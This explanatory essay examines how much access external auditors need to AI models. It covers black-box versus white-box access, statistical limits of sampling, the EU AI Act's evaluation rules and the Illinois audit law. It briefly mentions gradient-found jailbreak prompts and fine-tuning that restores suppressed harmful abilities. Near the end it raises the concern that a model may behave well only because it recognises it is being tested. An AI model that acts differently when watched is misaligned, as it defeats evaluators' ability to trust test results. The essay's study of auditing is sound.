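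Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare black-box access with three alternatives. Grey-box access shows part of a model's workings, such as its token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access provides information about the model, such as code, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

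Gradients make it easier to search for failures, and Casper and colleagues point out that even some black-box attacks depend on them. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by gradient search on an open model. An auditor with white-box access can also alter the model's activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to produce by changing the input.

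Internal states could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chat model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. The auditor could collect many even-handed answers and still miss a question that would reveal the problem. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers. But a classifier may fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

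Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, since a few harmful examples are sometimes enough to bring them back. This matters most if the weights might leak or customers can fine-tune the model. Documents help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if an unrepresentative group produced the training data, the auditor can check for that group's biases.

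None of this requires the provider to hand over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their procedures on the provider's servers through a remote interface, or visit the provider's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Companies have resisted deeper access. When Google lobbied on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

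### A practising auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, answered the paper's five criticisms of black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She has an interest in defending such audits because she sells them, but she also has practical experience with them.

| Criticism by Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
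| Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter on its inputs. | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. |
| A system can pass a test for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
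| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. |
| The results give little help in fixing a fault. | Fixing faults is a separate job, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. |

O'Neil concedes part of the argument in her first reply. An auditor can't obtain historical data by sending queries, so she gets it from companies that cooperate or through regulators that insist on it. That gives her more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it.

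She also doesn't fully answer the third criticism. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Historical data offers some protection because the company made those decisions before the audit began, but the company could still leave some of them out.

The law may require more explanation than O'Neil thinks useful. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation, and an auditor may have to check whether those explanations are accurate.

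### Measuring outcomes or ruling out hidden behaviour

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different tasks in mind. O'Neil and the regulator auditing the lender both want to know how a system has treated people. Suppose the lender's records cover 25,000 men and 25,000 women, with the same approval rates as in the regulator's 1,000 queries (62% and 51%). The margin of error on the gap between the rates would fall from 6.1 points to 0.9. The interval for their ratio would run from 0.81 to 0.84, so the regulator could conclude that the lender passes the four-fifths rule, and access to the model's weights would add little.

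Casper and colleagues are more concerned with failures that nobody has seen. Records of past use can't show what a model does when given a trigger that no user has sent, and random queries are unlikely to find one. They write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is right about the worst case, because 1,000 safe answers don't prove that the next one will be safe, but it is too pessimistic about averages, since a random sample puts limits on a failure rate however the model works.

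Access to a model's weights doesn't solve this problem either. It made almost no difference in Liu and Yang's study, and on AuditBench the best prompting tools did better than tools that used a model's internal activity. Weights helped more when the auditor could already describe the failure, as in Angell and colleagues' estimates of how often models give harmful answers. There is therefore stronger evidence that white-box access helps auditors measure or provoke a known kind of failure than that it reveals unknown ones.

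*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited. The paper also says query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the provider gives the auditor the same model and treatment as everyone else.

### What each kind of access saves

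An auditor negotiating for access should ask for whatever is scarcest in the planned audit.

| Extra access | What it makes less scarce | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| More queries | Answers for estimating rates and finding rare behaviour | Ground-truth labels |
| Scores | Information in each answer | Certainty that the scores reflect the decisions |
| A fixed model version | Answers that can be pooled or compared over time | Evidence about later versions |
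| Logs of real use | Realistic inputs, past answers and sometimes outcomes | Cases that have not occurred or that the provider left out |
| Training documents | Ideas about what to test | Evidence of how the model behaves |
| Weights | Queries, scores and a fixed version, plus gradients | Ground-truth labels, and proof that users get the same model |

An auditor who found no failures in 100,000 random queries could rule out a failure rate above 30 per million, compared with 3,000 per million for 1,000 queries. But a doctor would need 5,000 hours to read all 100,000 of the chat model's answers. Scores let the auditor learn more from each query, and methods such as BAFA, from Hartmann and colleagues, depend on them.

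A fixed model version matters when an audit takes a long time. If a rate limit spreads 1,000 queries over 20 days and the provider updates the model halfway through, only 500 answers describe the current version. The margin of error on a rate near 50% then rises from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that other researchers can't repeat an evaluation unless the same version remains available after newer ones replace it.

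Logs are the only item in the table that may come with ground-truth labels. A lender's records, for example, show which borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. For the chat model, logs would supply realistic questions, but a doctor would still have to judge the answers.

Documents can settle questions that queries can't. For instance, a contract might show whether the lender had permission to use its training data. An auditor who suspects that a language model has trained on a benchmark could search the training data for the benchmark's questions instead of inferring their presence from thousands of outputs.

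An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model as often as computing power allows, read exact scores and be sure the version stays the same. But the provider may serve a different version to its users, or add filters and instructions that the copy lacks.

### What European rules provide

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, including those behind leading chatbots. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

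Signatories to that chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, alongside their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The code requires "adequate" access, information, time and computing resources. Access can include activations, gradients, raw scores, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures, but only "as appropriate".

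The code gives a figure for only one of these resources, time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Its appendix on evaluations doesn't set a number of queries, require the provider to keep the model unchanged during the test, or require it to release the version that the evaluators tested. The appendix bars providers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for providers to learn which questions count.

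The code lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Unsafe health advice is not one of them, although providers must consider risks to public health when they look for other systemic risks. The code doesn't cover a specialised credit model like the lender's. The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, but amendments have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

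The European Commission has stronger powers than the evaluators that providers choose. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation, demand access to the model, and fine providers that refuse.

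The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and throughput for the interface, so the provider's usual rate limits need not constrain an evaluation. To keep its questions confidential, it can order the provider to turn off any logging that would record them, though the provider would still know that an evaluation was under way.

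The regulation doesn't mention keeping the model version fixed. The Commission sets the conditions of access in each decision, so it could probably require this. Obtaining the weights would also give it a fixed version.

These powers are new. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the regulation took effect. Before then, the Commission relied on companies to volunteer access. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. But after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still couldn't say whether it would get access to Mythos, which the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested.

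The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered independent external evaluations. The AI Office was requesting information rather than access to a model, but if the replies are insufficient, it can conduct its own evaluation.

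### An audit that may need no queries

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement, part of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only US AI law that requires third-party audits.

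The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which says the developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of the model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The audit provision doesn't mention queries, model outputs or a model version.

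An auditor could argue that it needs to test the model to judge whether the developer's risk assessments are sound. But it could probably complete the audit by only reading documents and interviewing staff. A favourable report would then show that the developer followed its own procedures, but not how the model behaves.

The report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, which could show whether any testing took place. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of disclosure, arguing that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. However, the developer can redact the published report, and DLA Piper notes that the act gives the state no explicit right to an unredacted copy.

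### How much time evaluators get

Evaluations have often been much shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 included the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

At the entry-level limit of 50 requests a minute mentioned earlier, an auditor could send about 500,000 queries in a week, but judging the answers takes much longer. A doctor who spends three minutes on each answer could grade 800 in a 40-hour week, or 3,200 in four weeks. If 2% of answers are unsafe, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point after one week and half a point after four.

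Charnock and colleagues point out that short evaluations also leave little time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a longer evaluation before release, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the released version.

Information from the developer can partly make up for limited access. OpenAI told METR, another research organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some reassurance without revealing those results. Full transcripts of internal tests would reveal more. Charnock and colleagues say such transcripts could help evaluators judge whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research raised this concern about Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

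### Proposed minimum standards

To make "appropriate" access more specific, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- *AL1* gives black-box access and minimal information. It may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- *AL2* adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.
- *AL3* gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

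The same access label can cover different things. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Black-box access before release can also include more than an ordinary customer gets, such as the model's raw reasoning or a version without safety training. The proposal separates access to the model, information about it and time, but doesn't treat the number of queries as a separate category.

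AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when an evaluator needs each kind of access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the developer.

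### Auditors nobody invited

The EU code, the Commission's powers and the Illinois act all grant access to auditors chosen by a provider or by the Commission. A university group that buys ordinary access to a chat model gets no extra time, information or queries under any of the three, and the provider's terms of service may restrict its tests.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that called for legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. These protect people who test a model in good faith from legal action and, under some proposals, from account suspension. A safe harbor would make the university group less likely to lose its access halfway through an audit or to avoid auditing the model at all, though it wouldn't give the group more queries or labels.
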